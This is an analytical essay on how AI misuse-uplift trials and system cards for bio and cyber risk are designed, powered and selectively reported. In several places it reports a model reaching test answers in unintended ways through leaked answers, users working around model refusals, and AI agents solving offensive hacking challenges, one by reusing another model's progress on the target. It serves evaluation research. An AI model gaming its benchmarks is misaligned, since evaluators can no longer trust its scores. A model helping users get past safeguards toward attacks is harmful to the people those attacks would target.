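The expected number of successes hardly changes from row to row. A trial needs about 20 successes in one arm and 40 in the other to distinguish a doubling of the success rate from chance, and when success is rare, it needs many more participants to reach those numbers. Failures add little information because nearly everyone in both arms fails.

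This conflicts with the Los Alamos advice to choose a task that almost nobody can finish without AI. Such a task works well if AI lets most people succeed, but no trial of practical size will detect a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2%.

Stricter statistical standards also require more participants. With the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, the experiment in the first row needs about 325 people per arm instead of 200. Adding the 0.005 significance threshold from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* raises this to about 500 per arm, or nearly 8,000 participant-hours.

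The laboratory trial had this problem. Under their original assumptions, Hong and colleagues needed about 75 people per arm for 90% power. At the 6.6% success rate they observed in the control arm, they calculate that they had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a doubling of the success rate, to 13.2%, would have taken about 320 people per arm at 80% power. On the same schedule, that would be around 100,000 participant-hours, compared with the roughly 23,900 scheduled for the trial.

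Whether a trial is too small depends on the size of the effect it needs to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. With 6.6% succeeding in the control arm, fewer than 60 people per arm would be enough to detect a fivefold gain with 95% power. The laboratory trial was larger than that, and the upper limit of its confidence interval for the ratio of success rates was 2.62. It therefore provides fairly good evidence against a fivefold gain on this task with mid-2025 models, but very little evidence about a doubling.

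### The Los Alamos pilot

One option is to stop trying for statistical power. The Los Alamos researchers argue for this based on a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The task was a routine exercise, to put a gene into bacteria and get them to make a protein. It took three days, and everyone could try twice.

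| Result | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The AI group was ahead on every measure, but the last row is almost no evidence of uplift. Five people in total produced a confirmed product. Because five is odd, the two equal-sized groups could not tie, and the AI group would have come out ahead half the time by chance alone.

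The experts' help makes the table harder to interpret. When volunteers got stuck, a specialist offered help, for example with wording another prompt, and those who could not continue received brief guidance before a second attempt. This let the researchers observe people at more stages. But because of the help, the later results compare the internet plus an expert with AI plus an expert, and a lone attacker would have no expert.

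The researchers learned more by watching the volunteers. In the trial run, the AI system with voice and video kept giving volunteers instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The text-based model used in the final version seemed to solve that problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Based on observations like these, which a table of passes and failures would not have included, the researchers suggest that developers could reduce misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

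### Describing behaviour or testing hypotheses

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects formal hypothesis tests because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because success is too hard to measure. The researchers would rather record the number and type of mistakes at each stage and how people used the AI, and give these observations as much weight as the numerical results.

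They still want larger studies where possible. Their rule of thumb is that the number of people in the AI arm should be about 1 divided by the probability that the imagined attacker gives up after a failure. If he gives up 1% of the time, the arm should have about 100 people. They reason that someone this persistent will make many attempts, so even a 1% chance of success on each attempt matters. With those odds, he would eventually succeed about half the time. But if each person in the study has a 1% chance of success, an arm of 100 people has only a 63% chance of producing even one success, and raising that to 95% would take about 300 people. The rule also doesn't cover how many people the control arm needs.

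The main objection to relying on description is that people differ, which is why experiments use random assignment and large groups. With five people in each arm, one unusually capable volunteer can account for the whole difference between the arms. Observers can't correct for this by watching closely, especially if they know who has AI and expect it to help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* likewise says that a study without a sound causal comparison can describe what happened but cannot support a claim about what AI access caused.

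A descriptive study is also a poor basis for calling a model safe. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers who find no significant difference to run an equivalence test. The researchers name in advance the range of effects they would consider harmless, then check whether the data rule out everything outside it. A small descriptive study can't pass this test because its data rule out almost no effect sizes.

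The two camps partly agree, since *Principles and Guidelines* also favours estimating the size of an effect over reporting only whether it is significant. Researchers can also do both kinds of work in one trial. Hong and colleagues registered a pass-or-fail primary outcome but also tracked how far each person got. At 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, a larger share of the AI arm than of the other arm completed the step, a pattern the primary outcome did not show. The steps follow one another, so the 21 results are not independent, and the analysis was exploratory. Still, the pattern is a good reason to make progress through the steps a main outcome in the next trial, with enough participants to measure it.

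### RAND's cyber trial

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 28 May 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, including novices and people with technical backgrounds, worked on security challenges. Half were randomly assigned to an AI arm and half to a control arm.

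The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws, and formed three complete attack chains. Participants had eight hours, so if everyone used the full time, the total would be about 1,250 participant-hours. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The estimates of uplift in completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues treat this as limited evidence that AI narrows the gap between skill levels, as other studies have found.

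An 18-point rise would be important if it were real, but splitting 157 people by both skill and AI access leaves small groups. If half the participants were novices, each arm had about 40 of them. Detecting a rise from, say, 10% to 28% with 80% power takes about 70 novices per arm. The trial could easily have missed an effect of that size, so its result is not good evidence that AI was useless to novices.

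AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. A trial that counted only completed chains would have missed this effect. The effect would matter outside the laboratory if beginners who get past the first obstacle then keep going for weeks.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither result was statistically significant. These figures leave out everyone who did not finish. If AI helped some slow novices complete a challenge they would otherwise have failed, their times would lower the average speed of the group with AI and make the gain look smaller.

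The models' safeguards also affected the result. Half of the people with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped with safeguards in place, when people had at most a day to get around a refusal.

### The same challenges with newer agents

On 25 June 2026, four weeks after the trial report, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to two newer Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, using Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer and act on the results. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and the model use cost less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts,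 and their main task during the runs was dealing with frozen processes.

This does not show that the first result was wrong. The trial tested people who used 2025 models as chatbots. By the time of the follow-up, the models, the software around them and the amount of work left to a human had all changed. The follow-up had no random assignment, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from letting models run commands themselves. A trial of 2025 models inside an agent program might have found more uplift than the chatbot trial.

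The follow-up also did not measure uplift directly, because it had no novice participants. Sperisen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges in under an hour. That inference is reasonable because the human operators did so little, but they were researchers who knew the challenges, could recognise a frozen process and knew what a solution looked like. A short trial with novices would show how many get stuck without that knowledge.

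The follow-up is much more informative because of the first trial, in which almost nobody in the control arm finished the harder chains. These challenges were therefore beyond most people without AI, so an agent that solves them with a few simple prompts gives strong grounds to expect a large uplift on these particular tasks. The change from almost no successes to success on every challenge is clear without a sample-size calculation.

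One agent found and used the progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, which saved it time and money. Its time and cost on that target therefore do not fairly measure what it could do from a fresh start. Testers can avoid this by restoring the target to its original state before each run. Sperisen and colleagues also take this as a warning to defenders that an agent might exploit a real system that somebody has only partly repaired after an earlier break-in.

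The challenges were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Nobody was watching for intruders or trying to stop them. AI may also help defenders, which a test of attack alone doesn't measure. The follow-up is good evidence about unprotected systems with known weaknesses, but much weaker evidence about a company with a competent security team.

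### Results outdated by newer models

The follow-up tested AI capabilities as of April 2026, before the trial report came out. When RAND published its finding of little uplift, agents that could solve every challenge were already on sale. Four months from the last session to publication is quick for a trial of this size, but a reader who took the report in May as a description of current AI would have been badly misled.

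A trial's tasks, scoring rules and control-arm results can be reused after its models are out of date, which is why RAND could run its follow-up so cheaply. The $20 paid for the models' work; experts had already designed the challenges, and participants had already put in their days of effort. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, report two remedies from interviews with practitioners that build on this reuse: shared libraries of standard tasks, and testing systems that keep a record of each version. Aguirre and colleagues suggest concentrating on bottlenecks, the steps where a little extra help would quickly lead to more successful attacks.

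Vaccaro and colleagues go further and propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores. They would fit an equation to past trials, weighting each benchmark by how well it predicts uplift. Researchers would then score a new model on the benchmarks and run a human trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift crossed a threshold. The Los Alamos researchers propose something similar. A few large studies would identify where uplift occurs, and experts would turn those points into tests that can be run on every new model.

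There is not yet enough data to trust such an equation. The January 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists nine public evaluations of people using AI for harmful tasks. Only five of them report an uplift ratio, and together they give nine ratios for different models and tasks, ranging from 0.94 to 2.5. RAND's two studies raise another problem, because an equation fitted to people using chatbots would have had no data on agents that do the work themselves.

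Reusing old tasks also stops working once models solve all of them, because models with perfect scores can't be ranked. Sperisen and colleagues think that capture-the-flag exercises are close to that point, and want tests with live defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Such tests are much more complex and expensive to build. Their results also depend on the defenders' skill, so a matched comparison would need equally skilled defenders in both arms, which means recruiting more specialists.

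## How selective reporting changes the result

An experiment on attack capability can produce dozens of results, because researchers can break the data down by task, type of participant, model and scoring method. A press release has room for two or three of them. Selective reporting means leaving out some outcomes, groups, models or runs in a way that changes the conclusion.

Selective reporting differs from fraud in that every published number can be correct. A researcher who reports only the best of several genuine scores still misleads readers, often unintentionally, because people tend to write about whichever result looks most interesting.

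An honest summary leaves out only what would not change a reader's conclusion. Withholding for security is a separate case, because the researchers say that something is missing and why. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry, accepts that evaluators may withhold findings that would help an attacker and datasets that contain safety-critical information. A team can keep its scoring guide secret for these reasons and still publish every score and the number of tasks it ran.

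Selective reporting can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A company about to release a model has a commercial reason to prefer reassuring results, while academics and campaigners get more attention for alarming ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites precedents from other industries, such as the drug company Merck obscuring worrying data about Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it.

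### What researchers can select

| Choice | How it can exaggerate danger | How it can hide danger |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Report only the one stage of an attack where AI helped | Report only completed attacks when almost nobody completes one |
| Subgroup | Report only the skill level that gained most | Report only an average in which a gain for a few people disappears |
| Model | Report only the highest-scoring of several models | Report only the version with safeguards on |
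| Run | Report the best of many attempts | Report an early run with weak elicitation and leave out a stronger one |
| Comparison group | Compare AI users with novices and leave out specialists who did as well | Compare a new model only with its equally capable predecessor |

An early RAND study shows how much a study's result can depend on one group. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND asked 15 groups of three people to plan a biological attack on paper, some with a chatbot and some without. Partway through, the researchers noticed that some groups were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features, so they added a group that was very experienced with such models. Its average score was almost double that of the corresponding groups.

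If RAND had published only the score of the group it added, whose members were experienced AI users, AI would have seemed to double the quality of an attack plan. Leaving that group out would have hidden what experienced users could do. RAND reported the group's score alongside the others and concluded that who was in a group seemed to matter more than whether the group had a chatbot. The added group was also good at reading scientific literature, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of skill with AI.

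### The best of five set-ups

Selection among runs is easy to overlook because testers have a good reason to try several versions of a test. Suppose a team tests a model in five set-ups, each with its own prompts and tools, and makes ten attempts with each. Unknown to the team, the true success rate is 20% in every set-up, the same as the average for people without AI.

Each set-up should succeed twice in ten attempts, but chance will push some above that and some below. If F(k) is the probability that one set-up succeeds at most k times, the probability that all five do so is F(k)⁵. The probabilities for the best of the five follow from this:

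| Successes in ten attempts | Probability for one set-up | Probability for the best of five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 67.8% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 38.2% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 32.1% |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 15.4% |

On average, the best of the five set-ups succeeds 3.5 times out of ten, a score of 35%. If the team publishes only that score beside the human average of 20%, readers see a 15-point advantage for AI that comes only from picking the best set-up. With twenty set-ups, the expected best score would be about 45%.

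The same selection can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. The worst of the five set-ups has an expected score of about 7%, so a team that published only that one would make the model look much weaker than people without AI. Pooling all 50 attempts gives the correct expected score of 20%.

Running more attempts reduces the bias, because chance affects each score less. With 100 attempts per set-up, the best of five would score about 25% on average. Scoring the winning set-up on a fresh run removes the bias entirely, because the new attempts played no part in choosing it.

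It is still reasonable to look for the best set-up, because a determined attacker would do the same, and if the set-ups really differ, the average understates what the attacker could achieve. But the team has to publish how many set-ups it tried and how each one scored. It should treat the human scores the same way, because the best of five people who each have a true success rate of 20% would also score about 35%.

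### The Active Site trial

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues produced mixed results, and the researchers published all of them. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, over eight weeks from June to August 2025. Novices in the AI arm could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers.

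Participants worked on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together the tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three middle tasks.

| Outcome | Success rate with AI ÷ rate without | P value |
|---|---|---|
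| Primary outcome (three middle tasks) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquid | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Producing a virus | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.290 |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the primary outcome, at 5.2% against 6.6%. Only nine people achieved the primary outcome, so one more success in the AI arm and one fewer in the control arm would have given the AI arm the higher rate.

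The paper contains several other results, and each could have produced a headline of its own:

| Result published alone | Headline it would support | What the headline would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without completed the primary outcome | AI does not help novices in the laboratory | The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect |
| Among regular attenders, 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without grew cells successfully (P = 0.025) | AI significantly improves novices' laboratory skills | The result for all participants was not significant |
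| A pooled estimate puts success on a typical task at 1.42 times the rate without AI | AI makes novices 40% more likely to succeed | The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62 |
| A larger share of the AI arm completed 21 of 22 steps | AI puts novices ahead at almost every step | The AI arm did no better on the primary outcome |
| AI users' belief that the models were helping them fell between weeks 2 and 8 | Novices lose faith in AI once they try real work | AI users grew cells about six days sooner |

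### Why each headline would mislead

Regular attenders were the 128 people, 64 in each arm, who came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Counting only them weakens random assignment's protection against bias, because AI may have affected who kept coming.

Excluding the other 25 people changed the finding only slightly. Among all participants, 53 of 77 with AI and 42 of 76 without it grew cells successfully. Among regular attenders, 51 of 64 with AI and 40 of 64 without it did. The exclusion removed two successes from each arm and raised the ratio of success rates only from 1.25 to 1.28, but the P value fell from 0.059 to 0.025, crossing the usual 0.05 threshold. A reader who saw only one of the P values would think the evidence that AI helped was either clear or absent, when it was modest in both analyses.

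Two choices in the statistical analysis also made a benefit from AI more likely to appear significant. First, the tests were one-sided, so they could detect only a benefit. Two-sided tests, which also allow for harm, would roughly double the P values, to about 0.12 for everyone and 0.05 for regular attenders. Second, Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing four secondary outcomes. If AI had no effect and the four tests were independent, at least one would still be significant 18.5% of the time. The researchers argue that each task involves a distinct skill, so an adjustment would be too strict. That is reasonable, but a single significant result is weaker evidence without the adjustment.

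The researchers produced the pooled estimate after seeing the data. They combined the five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and in people's skill, then used it to predict the effect on a similar task. If the model is right, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying within the credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The model's best estimate is a modest benefit, with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

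Pooling results across tasks makes better use of sparse data than analyzing a single task, and three alternative models gave broadly similar estimates. But pooling also lets results on easier tasks influence the estimate for harder ones. Someone worried mainly about the hardest step in an attack may not accept AI's effect on growing cells as a guide to its effect on that step.

The pattern across the 22 steps suggests that AI mostly helped people get started. The control arm led on only one step, the final completion of the DNA task. On that task, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the control arm because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. People could attempt the virus task only after keeping cells alive, so part of the AI arm's lead on that task may come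 from its lead in growing cells.

Participants' opinions are a poor substitute for any of these measurements. Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. AI users grew less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the control arm grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Together, the results are consistent with a small or moderate benefit concentrated in the early stages of the work, but they don't establish one. The trial's low statistical power affects all of them. Even if AI had tripled the odds of achieving the primary outcome, the trial would have had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect. The data therefore don't support a headline that AI made no difference, or one that it made novices 40% more successful.

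### What pre-registration and blinding allow readers to check

Hong and colleagues registered the primary outcome before participants started work, so readers can rank these results by importance. Without that record, nobody outside the team could tell whether growing cells had been the main question from the start or was chosen later because it gave the lowest P value.

Pre-registration does not mean that a plan can never change. The researchers made several changes and disclosed them:

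- On the second day they relaxed the accuracy that participants needed in the first task before moving on, because few were reaching it.
- They replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes.
- After the study they lowered the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little material to reach it.

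The people who made the last change, moving the success threshold after the work was finished, did not know which participants had used AI. They could make success more common overall, but they could not deliberately favour one arm. In an ordinary study the change would be alarming, because researchers can use a late change to turn failures into successes for the group they favour. The new threshold was set to match what the researchers' own staff achieved. Publishing the success rates under both thresholds would show readers how much the change mattered.

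Hong and colleagues registered their full statistical plan later than the pre-registration, after the study had begun but before they learned who was in which arm. They published the plan and the analysis code, so an outsider can check which analyses they planned and which they added later.

These safeguards matter more because the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial, and staff at several AI companies helped design and run it. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design, and readers can check the analysis against a dated plan without relying on anyone's word.

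### OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4

An argument over an older study shows what can happen when there is no agreed primary outcome. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Everyone answered questions about five stages of making a biological threat, and no one did any lab work. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but researchers still make the same kinds of statistical choices.

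The main measure was accuracy, which specialists scored out of 10 without knowing who had used AI. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness scores were also higher with GPT-4, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant and that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

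Experts gained more than students, but the two groups used different models. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent time trying to get around its refusals. A headline saying that AI helps experts most would therefore be misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* system card describes a similar later study in which both experts and novices were assigned to use the internet, the normal model or a research version without refusals. This design makes it possible to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the model version.

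### The dispute over the significance threshold

The GPT-4 study had five measures: accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how hard people found the task. With five stages and two groups of participants, that makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had made no difference and the comparisons were independent, an average of 2.5 would have been significant at the 0.05 level by chance, and the chance of at least one significant result would have been 92%.

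OpenAI guarded against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. OpenAI does not give the divisor, but if it was 50, the threshold for each test would have been 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001.

The correction prevents researchers from picking out a lucky result, but it also makes real effects harder to detect. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. At the 0.001 level, the difference has to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the same power. The study could therefore miss effects that most people would call large.

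OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this was the test that mattered, because the obvious question was whether AI makes people more accurate, and a single question fixed in advance needs no correction. He thought OpenAI had, probably by accident, done the opposite of fishing for a significant result and under-reported the risk.

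Marcus has a strong case that 50 separate tests were a poor way to answer one question. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when results are related, as they are here, because the same people answered all five sets of questions. But OpenAI's publication mentions no pre-registration, so nobody can show that total accuracy was chosen as the primary outcome before the data came in. With two groups and five measures, there were ten possible totals to report, and choosing accuracy after seeing the data would also be selective reporting.

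Some of Marcus's own evidence has this weakness. He points out that experts with GPT-4 did better in all five stages when he counted people who scored at least 8 out of 10, and he compares this with five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the stages are not independent like coin tosses, because a few stronger experts who happened to be in the GPT-4 group could have put it ahead in every stage.

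He also highlights one stage in which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of 25 without it, and describes the experts with GPT-4 as four times more likely to succeed. With so few successes, chance would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour about 17% of the time, even if GPT-4 made no difference. This is also the most striking result from several stages. OpenAI published the results at other score thresholds too, so readers can see how much the result depends on choosing 8.

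Walsh raises a different problem, which changing the significance threshold would not fix. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for correct later steps. Someone who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who found nothing useful, and any help that GPT-4 gave with later steps would not show up.

The footnote had little influence on how people heard about the study. *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024) followed OpenAI's own summary, as did other news coverage. "At most" was the least justified part of that summary, because researchers can only say an effect is at most mild if they can rule out larger ones, and a study with 25 people per group could not do that well.

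OpenAI itself warned, as Vaccaro and colleagues later did, that missing a danger in a safety test may do more harm than raising a false alarm. Marcus asked for a larger group of experts and a single pre-registered test without the correction. Both sides would then have had to accept the result either way.

### The STREAM checklist

Most safety tests reach the public through system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is an attempt to standardise what those documents contain. Researchers at Stanford University, SecureBio and other organisations wrote it after consulting 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks on chemical and biological risks, but gives only preliminary guidance on human trials, in an appendix.

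The checklist has 28 items in six groups:

- the threat that the test relates to, and which results would raise or remove concern
- how the test was built and graded
- the exact model, its safeguards and the elicitation
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- human scores or another comparison
- how the developer interpreted the results

Several items in STREAM make selective reporting harder. A developer that states how many runs it conducted cannot easily present the best of ten as a typical score. A developer that says in advance which results would change its conclusion has less freedom to explain away a bad result. STREAM also asks developers to report notable disagreements over what the results mean.

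The STREAM checklist measures only how well developers report a test, so a badly designed benchmark can meet every item. It also cannot reveal a test that a developer ran but never mentioned, because reviewers apply most of the items to one published test at a time. Only a list of planned tests, made before anyone knows the results, would expose such an omission.

### What three developers left out in 2025

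In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports predate STREAM and were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, then all three authors resolved any differences in the scores. They invited each company to object before they finished. All three had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other people could reasonably score some items differently.

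Some items are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, and counting each set once leaves 23. Of these, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any report. The reports on o3 and Opus 4 at least partly met 11 items for their best-documented tests, while the Gemini report met no more than five for any test.

Reed and colleagues emphasize three of the seven missing items. One is an example question with its answer, which no report included. This omission matters most for private tests, because outsiders can't look up the questions. Anthropic, for instance, gave results for 33 private questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether these tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with the sensitive parts removed.

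The second omission was a full description of elicitation, without which a low score is hard to interpret. The third was a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine the results to judge whether risk was higher. Without a rule for combining them, a developer with ten mixed results can emphasise whichever ones support the decision it wants to make.

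Leaving out expert scores affected how dangerous Gemini 2.5 Pro looked. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed steady improvement but not how it compared with people. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. The experts had answered a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

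In the other case, OpenAI gave o3 a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct choice per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. When the test's creators later required models to identify every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. OpenAI's choice of format was not necessarily selective, since the creators recommended the harder one only after OpenAI published its report. But a reader who didn't know that the format mattered could have concluded from the first scores that progress had stopped.

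Many developers had no human trial to report. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers by a non-profit that works on AI risk, lists one only for Anthropic. That trial had groups of eight to ten people, who spent up to two days writing a plan. The entry for OpenAI is "None", although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study the year before.

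### System cards in 2026

Several system cards from 2026 include information of the kind that Reed and colleagues found missing or inconsistent.

Selective reporting can also affect comparisons with humans. According to *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the card gives the model's score on a virology test (57.4%) beside an expert baseline of 22.1%. The card also reports a virology uplift trial, in which average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of Mythos Preview. The second score is about 2.5 times the first, but this ratio uses the highest of several scores, so it has some of the same bias as the best-of-five example.

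The changelog of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives new scores on a general web-search test, after an improved check found 11 cases in which the model had reached answers in unintended ways. When Anthropic removed the leaked answers and reran those problems, the model still solved eight. The score for a multi-agent set-up fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Among the single-agent set-ups, Anthropic rechecked only the one with the best score. This can lower the best score while leaving undeserved successes in the others, so the gaps between set-ups may no longer be accurate. Readers can allow for this only because Anthropic disclosed which set-ups it rechecked.

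Correcting the stated conditions of a test can change what a score means. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first stated that a model had a limit of one million tokens, the units of text that it processes. Six days later, the company corrected this to say that there was no limit. A model that scores poorly with unlimited tokens has less room to improve than one that was cut off.

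Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as intended. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added details of which of these tests its researchers had built after training the model. The details help readers judge whether the model might have been trained on something close to the test. OpenAI also added that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

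In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 has not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If the card had reported only that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, it would have been accurate but far more reassuring.

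Developers still commonly compare new models with their own products. In the summary of its September 2026 card, Anthropic compares the cyber abilities of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with those of its earlier models. This shows whether the new models are stronger, but not how much they add to what a person could do without AI.

None of these disclosures supplies the three items that Reed and colleagues stressed: an example question, a full account of elicitation and the evidence that would have changed the conclusion. Establishing how often 2026 cards include them would take another item-by-item comparison. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting test results in a common format, looked far beyond safety testing, covering 101,843 results from 5,816 models, and still found systematic gaps in what developers report.

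## What makes a technique sensitive

Researchers sometimes leave example questions, prompts or transcripts out of a report because these could help an attacker. That reason justifies only some of these omissions. To judge which ones, a reader needs to know what makes a detail dangerous to publish.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined most of the vocabulary. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that true information will cause harm, or enable someone to cause it, if it spreads. He lists about thirty kinds, and three of them matter most here:

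- A data hazard is a specific, usable detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a bomb.
- An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without the details. A capable developer may be able to work out the rest, and sometimes it is enough to know that somebody else has succeeded.
- An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a possibility that was already public but that attackers had neglected.

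Attention hazards exist because there are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to search for the most promising ones. Experts who openly discuss their worst vulnerabilities do part of that search for the attacker. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples, neither of which required anyone to publish a method. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that those powers considered such weapons useful and started its own programme. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start one too.

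Bostrom warns that a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea can also attract attention, because an attacker who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

Zhang and colleagues describe their biology study as an attention hazard, because people can learn from it that novices with AI can match experts. They published it anyway, with aggregated results and no operational detail, and argue that concealing the finding would have kept others from preparing safeguards.

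### Secrets, dangerous topics and embarrassing results

A technique, or a detail of one, is sensitive if publishing it would make a harmful act materially easier. This definition is narrower than Bostrom's category of information hazards, which is too broad for deciding what to withhold because it also includes football spoilers and embarrassment over unflattering facts.

The risk of misuse makes a technique sensitive, whether or not it is secret. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends keeping some training data private, partly because it could be misused and partly because it is proprietary. Only the first reason makes the data sensitive. Governments classify much of the evidence on chemical and biological risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but a classified document may contain nothing that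 an attacker could use. A published method can still be sensitive.

A dangerous topic is an equally poor guide to whether a technique is sensitive. A newspaper article about nerve gas may contain no usable detail. Advice on rescuing a failed laboratory procedure may help with dangerous work even if it never mentions a weapon. Lewis and colleagues describe American rules that covered seven kinds of experiment on a list of organisms and toxins, and point out that hazardous work could easily fall outside them. Researchers can use a list of topics as a reminder to be careful, but they still have to look at the content.

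An embarrassing result harms the reputation of a developer or a research team. If a model answers 40% of harmful requests, that figure is embarrassing, while the exact wording that got past its safeguards may be sensitive. Calling the figure a hazard would protect the developer from criticism and make outside checks harder. Such checks already seem uncommon, though the evidence is limited. In a small pilot with a single coder, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found that none of ten AI alignment papers cited an independent replication, third-party audit or external red-team study of its central claim.

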